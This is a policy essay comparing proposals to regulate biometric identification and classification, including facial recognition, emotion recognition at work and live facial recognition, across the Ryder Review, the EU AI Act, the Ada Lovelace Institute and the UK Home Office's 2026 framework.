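Ryder saw workplace monitoring grow while he was preparing the Review, because the pandemic had moved so much work online. In one survey, over a quarter of large firms had introduced remote monitoring or planned to, but that figure covers all kinds of monitoring, much of which doesn't use biometrics. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) found that only a small proportion of workers had experienced biometrics at work, while the union UNISON said its members were seeing biometrics used more for timekeeping and sickness absence.

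One of Ryder's examples is a facial recognition tool that the accountancy firm PwC developed to check whether people working from home had left their screens. PwC designed it for financial firms with strict compliance rules, and critics feared that employers would use it for other purposes. Ryder does not say how many firms used it, or whether it checked who was at the screen. If it did, it was identifying people and Article 9 applied, but if it only detected an empty chair, it may never have produced biometric data.

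Ryder also mentions call centres, where software analyses speech and text to judge sentiment and predict how customers will behave. Judging mood from the sound of a voice is emotion recognition, which EU law now largely prohibits employers from using on staff, while judging it from a transcript involves no biometric data. His source is a market report on call-centre services, which can show that suppliers were selling such software but not that it identified feelings correctly.

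The trade union Prospect found that 80% of the workers it polled were uncomfortable with camera monitoring, and similarly high proportions opposed other methods, such as recording keystrokes. The poll measures attitudes, so it cannot show that monitoring harmed anyone or broke the law. But it gives a reason to doubt consent at work, since many employees who agree to camera monitoring may dislike it.

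The strongest legal argument in this part of the Review comes from a report for the TUC by the equality lawyers Allen and Masters. They found companies using video analysis and automated interviews in recruitment, and AI in decisions about pay and promotion. They argued that technology as intrusive as facial recognition may be difficult or even impossible to justify in "more mundane commercial contexts". An employer who wants to hire faster usually cannot argue, as a police force sometimes can, that it is protecting people's safety. This was their opinion of how the law should apply, and no regulator or court had yet confirmed it in the cases Ryder cites.

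The ICO (2024) reached a similar conclusion in February 2024, when it ordered Serco Leisure and several associated organisations to stop scanning employees' faces and fingerprints to record their attendance. The organisations had unlawfully processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 people at 38 leisure centres. The ICO found that they had not shown the scanning to be necessary or proportionate, because staff could have used ID cards or fobs. Managers had presented the scans as a requirement for being paid and had not actively offered an alternative, and the ICO thought staff were unlikely to feel able to refuse. The organisations had three months to stop and to destroy any data that the law did not require them to keep.

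The order gives employees some of the protection that schoolchildren have by statute, although they depend on the regulator to enforce it. But the case concerned identifying workers as they clocked in, so it is less useful as a guide to software that judges a worker's mood or a candidate's character. An employer using that software could argue that Article 9 does not apply, but would still have to show that the processing was necessary. Necessity is harder to judge here than in Serco's case, because a fob can record attendance as well as a face scan does, while enthusiasm has no similarly simple measure. The regulator would also have to consider whether the software can measure enthusiasm at all. In March 2026 the ICO was preparing a report on automated decisions in recruitment, based partly on voluntary discussions with employers.

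## Competing views on how to regulate these uses

Ryder wanted one statute covering both public bodies and companies, with comparable safeguards for identification and classification. Other proposals would base the rules on the risk of each use, ban or suspend the worst uses, or start with public bodies and give companies a separate code.

### Grading the rules by risk

In April 2021 the European Commission published a draft AI Act that divided AI systems into four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures* (2022), a policy report that accompanied the Review, summarises how the draft treated biometrics. The draft would have prohibited police from using live facial recognition (LFR) in public places, with some potentially broad exceptions. It generally put emotion recognition and "biometric categorisation", the EU's term for classification,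 at a lower risk level, where the main duty was to tell people that the system was operating.

Ryder called this distinction between identification and categorisation artificial because he thought either could intrude seriously on people's rights. His criticism is fair for a shopping centre that reads visitors' moods, since the draft would have required little more than a notice to them. But the draft was stricter in two of the settings that worried him most. It treated AI for selecting job candidates as high-risk, along with lie detectors and emotion recognition in policing and border control. Their suppliers would have had to test and document these systems and make human oversight possible.

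EU lawmakers then tightened the rules on classification. Their 2024 AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Tiredness and pain do not count as emotions, so a haulage company can still check whether its drivers are falling asleep. Nor does detecting a smile count as emotion recognition, unless the operator uses the smile to infer an emotion.

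The Act also prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include age, sex or health, and the ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorisation in law enforcement. The Act classes most other emotion recognition, and most other categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics, as high-risk. Organisations must also tell people when they are exposed to either kind of system, except for some lawful uses in detecting crime.

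The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act scheduled the notice duty and the high-risk duties on these systems to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027.

The adopted Act weakens Ryder's objection to grading, because it does not always treat classification more leniently than identification. The Act bars employers in the EU from using software to read their employees' emotions but not from recognising their faces, although data protection law might bar that too. Its definition of biometric data also drops the requirement, which Ryder kept, that the data can identify someone uniquely. A camera too coarse to tell one shopper from another could therefore still fall within the Act if its output is personal data.

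Grading the rules by risk also leaves more effort for the cases that need it. Under Ryder's proposals, a shop that counts men and women at the door would have to carry out the same kinds of checks as an employer that rejects candidates because of their expressions. The shop might reasonably object to the cost, and a regulator with limited staff would do better to examine the employer. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which commissioned the review, called for risk-based law in *An Eye on the Future* (2025).

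Industry has asked for predictable rules as well as proportionate ones. Sue Daley of techUK, a technology trade association, said in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that the association's members support "clear, consistent regulation". Gikay (2026), an academic lawyer, argued in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* that primary legislation on police use should set general rules and key safeguards, and secondary instruments should set the details. This structure resembles Ryder's combination of a statute and codes. It would let lawmakers give every use the same basic duties and add stricter ones where the risk is greater.

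It is difficult to decide which uses to ban and which to allow. HireVue's interview software, for example, combined scores for qualities such as enthusiasm and conscientiousness into an overall rating of employability. Under the EU Act, an employer probably could not use the enthusiasm score, because enthusiasm is close to an emotion, but the conscientiousness score would probably be lawful and classed as high-risk. Yet a candidate might lose the job because of either score, and a face may be no better a guide to conscientiousness than to enthusiasm.

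Public opinion gives some support to grading. In a July 2019 survey of 4,109 UK adults commissioned by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 54% were comfortable with using facial recognition to unlock phones and 50% with using it instead of passports at airports. But 77% were uncomfortable with shops using it to track customers, and 76% with its use in recruitment. The survey is now seven years old. It shows that people care about the setting, but its questions were about facial recognition in general, so it doesn't show how they would rank classification against identification.

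### Prohibiting or suspending some uses

Two European data protection bodies thought the draft AI Act permitted too much: the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion in June 2021, they called for a ban on AI that uses biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds on which EU law forbids discrimination. They also wanted to ban emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions such as some health uses. The adopted Act bans only some of these uses. A shopping centre may still estimate its visitors' sex and mood if it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and for notifying people.

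Prohibition makes most sense for uses that no amount of testing would make acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of the Chinese government, which has used facial recognition to distinguish Uighurs from the Han majority and to track and control their movements. Making that software more accurate would make it more dangerous. With emotion recognition, the problem is often inaccuracy. If software cannot tell what people feel, an employer has no real benefit to weigh against the intrusion.

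In *Countermeasures*, the Institute went further than Ryder, recommending a moratorium until Parliament passed comprehensive legislation. The moratorium would cover one-to-many identification in publicly accessible spaces, as well as classification in the public sector, for public services or in publicly accessible spaces. Some press reports attributed this proposal to the Review, but the suspension Ryder recommended covered only LFR.

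The Institute's moratorium would also have left out private employers that analysed candidates' faces in online interviews. They would not have been using the software in a public place or for a public service, so they could have continued until the new law came into force.

That law would have been stricter than Ryder's. The Institute defined biometric data as data about a person's physical characteristics that someone can measure, record and quantify, whether or not it could identify the person. This would cover the sensor that estimates stress from skin moisture, which Ryder's definition may miss. But the definition is so broad that, read literally, it would also count a bathroom scale that advises its owner to lose weight as a biometric technology.

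Every biometric technology would have to meet standards of accuracy, reliability and scientific validity. The validity standard would address a gap in Ryder's accuracy assessment, because suppliers of mood-reading software would have to test more than how well it recognises expressions. A new regulator would help to develop the standards and could set temporary ones until they were ready.

Under the Institute's scheme, the regulator would have decided whether a use was proportionate if it was in the public sector, in public services or in a publicly accessible space, or if it led to a significant decision about a person. Ryder would have left most of this judgement to the organisation using the technology, after some consultation or authorisation. The Institute applied its scheme to HireVue, whose customers included Unilever and Hilton. HireVue would have had to prove that its system was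 valid before any employer used it on real candidates. The regulator would still have had to approve the use, and could have issued a binding code on emotion recognition in employment.

HireVue removed facial analysis from its product after a campaign group complained to the US regulator. By then, more than 100 employers had used the system. The case is a good argument for checking validity in advance, but approving each use would take a lot of work, because a regulator would have to consider every shop that wanted to classify its customers. The Institute does not estimate how many decisions that would involve or what they would cost.

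The Institute's evidence on public attitudes supports limits more clearly than bans. In its 2019 survey, 65% of respondents disagreed with a government ban on all police use of facial recognition, but 55% wanted the government to restrict that use to specific circumstances. A larger share, 70%, agreed that companies should pause sales of the technology for use in schools until the public had been consulted further.

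The Institute also convened the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a group of 50 adults who spent more than 60 hours in workshops learning about and discussing biometrics. Its members wanted new legislation, minimum standards and an independent body with real powers, but did not call for sweeping bans. They also wanted explicit consent and a way to opt out of less serious uses, such as age checks in shops. One member did not want software to guess their sexuality from their soft voice and slight lisp, as strangers do.

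Campaigners were still divided over prohibition in 2026. Privacy International (2026) argued that the government should first ask whether to deploy these technologies at all, and should prohibit those that pose "too grave a harm". Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) favoured a model inspired by the EU Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned against copying that Act and called for broad prohibitions on public and private use of LFR.

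### Legislating for public bodies first

The UK government began with a much narrower proposal than Ryder's. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) welcomed the Ryder Review, the Institute's 2025 report and a 2024 report from the Alan Turing Institute, but proposed a law that would apply only to law enforcement. Companies would remain under data protection law, although the government would consider whether they should have "due regard" to the new rules.

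There are good reasons to start with police use. Police officers can stop and arrest people, and after *Bridges* they need a clear legal basis for using LFR. There is also much better evidence about police use than about companies' use, as Ryder admitted. A narrow law can deal with known problems without waiting for years of research on shops and employers. But the Home Office also wanted to give the police enough confidence to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale". A law could achieve that without doing much about the uses outside policing that concerned Ryder.

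Question 2 of the Home Office consultation asked whether the law should cover "inferential" technology, which analyses the body and its movements to infer things such as a person's emotions or actions. The examples included polygraphs and software that alerts the police when someone repeatedly paces a known suicide spot. This category is in one respect broader than Ryder's definition of biometric data, because it does not depend on whether the data could identify anyone. The Home Office also said that how far a system interferes with privacy depends partly on whether it locates people, identifies them or makes inferences about them, but it did not rank the three.

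JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the framework to cover tools that classify, profile or infer information about people, individually or in groups. This would have put Ryder's second recommendation into effect for law enforcement. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that the government was still refining the framework, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

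The government published its response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), on 4 November 2026. It promised a statute for "law enforcement and other public bodies" and a new independent oversight body. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the statute would apply to other public bodies when they use biometrics for law enforcement or certain kinds of safeguarding. If so, it would not cover a council that put up a mood-reading advertising screen.

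The Home Office's announcement and the introduction to its response refer to facial recognition and other technologies, but do not say whether those include emotion recognition or software that sorts people by age, sex or ethnicity. The government plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced in Parliament on 17 November. The definitions in that Bill will matter more than the broad phrase "similar technologies" in the response's title.

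The Home Office promised a separate "legal code" for businesses, including shops, that use facial recognition "to tackle crime". This is a change from the consultation, and it could help shoppers whom staff have wrongly put on watchlists. But a code limited to tackling crime would leave out advertising screens, interview software and call centres that monitor their employees' moods. These are the private uses closest to Ryder's concerns about classification.

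William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics and public surveillance cameras, welcomed the code. However, in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the government would make companies comply with it, what the statute itself would contain, and whether the new oversight body would have enough resources. The Home Office has said that the body could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules, but it did not announce an equivalent power over shops. Without one, companies might treat the code as voluntary, as the existing surveillance camera code is for them.

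The government also relied on a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, whose results the Home Office printed in its consultation. Police use of LFR to tackle crime was always acceptable to 24%, usually to 35%, sometimes to 29% and never to 8%. Support depended on the offence, with 88% accepting LFR for terrorism and 56% for antisocial behaviour. These results are good evidence that most people want the police to have the technology, at least for serious crime. They do not show what people think of the same technology in shops, or of emotion recognition anywhere.

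The older survey suggests people worry more about companies than the police. In 2019, only 29% were uncomfortable with police use, compared with 77% for shops tracking customers. The comparison is not quite fair, since people might react differently to a shop that looks for thieves. Still, it gives the government little reason to think the public wants regulation of companies to wait.

### Where the proposals differ

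The table applies the main proposals to three private uses. It assumes that the operator also complies with data protection law.

| Proposal | Advertising screen that estimates age, sex and mood | Software that scores job candidates' enthusiasm from their faces | Supermarket watchlist using LFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryder | Checks before use, some of them published | Checks before use, some of them published | Suspension until the statute and binding code exist |
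| EU AI Act | High-risk duties and a notice | Probably a ban | High-risk duties |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022 | Moratorium, then validity standards and the regulator's approval | Validity standards and the regulator's approval once the law is in force | Moratorium, then validity standards and the regulator's approval |
| Home Office, 2026 | Existing law only | Existing law only | Separate code for businesses |

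The choice between equal and graded safeguards matters less than it first appears, because Ryder would have allowed codes to impose extra duties on particular uses, and the EU places its strictest rules on some kinds of classification. The practical difference is that the EU's lawmakers wrote the main prohibitions and risk levels into the Act, whereas Ryder would have left much of the grading to whoever wrote the codes. Codes are easier to update, but companies can lobby for weaker ones with much less public attention than lobbying Parliament would attract.

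A validity standard would deal better with weak emotion recognition than a general ban, because it would keep unproven products off the market while allowing any that turned out to work, such as a medical tool. But it would not stop software that accurately sorts people by ethnicity so that someone can treat them worse. A ban on that software is simpler and safer, with exceptions for uses such as checking a system for bias.

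People also disagree about whether companies need the same rules as the police. Page argues for consistent standards, using the example of someone who walks past a police live facial recognition van and then into a Sainsbury's. Two systems scan the same face within minutes, but the person's remedies for a mistake depend on "who is behind the camera, not in front of it". The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* takes the opposite view, recommending that codes for England and Wales cover all law enforcement bodies but not retailers. This is awkward for Ryder, who used Scotland's code as his model for binding codes. The ICO wanted data protection law, which already applies to both sectors, to remain central.

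A separate code for business could still protect people well, since a shop and a police force have different powers and reasons for using biometrics. The code would need to cover uses for profit as well as crime prevention, and someone would need the power to enforce it, but the government has so far promised neither.
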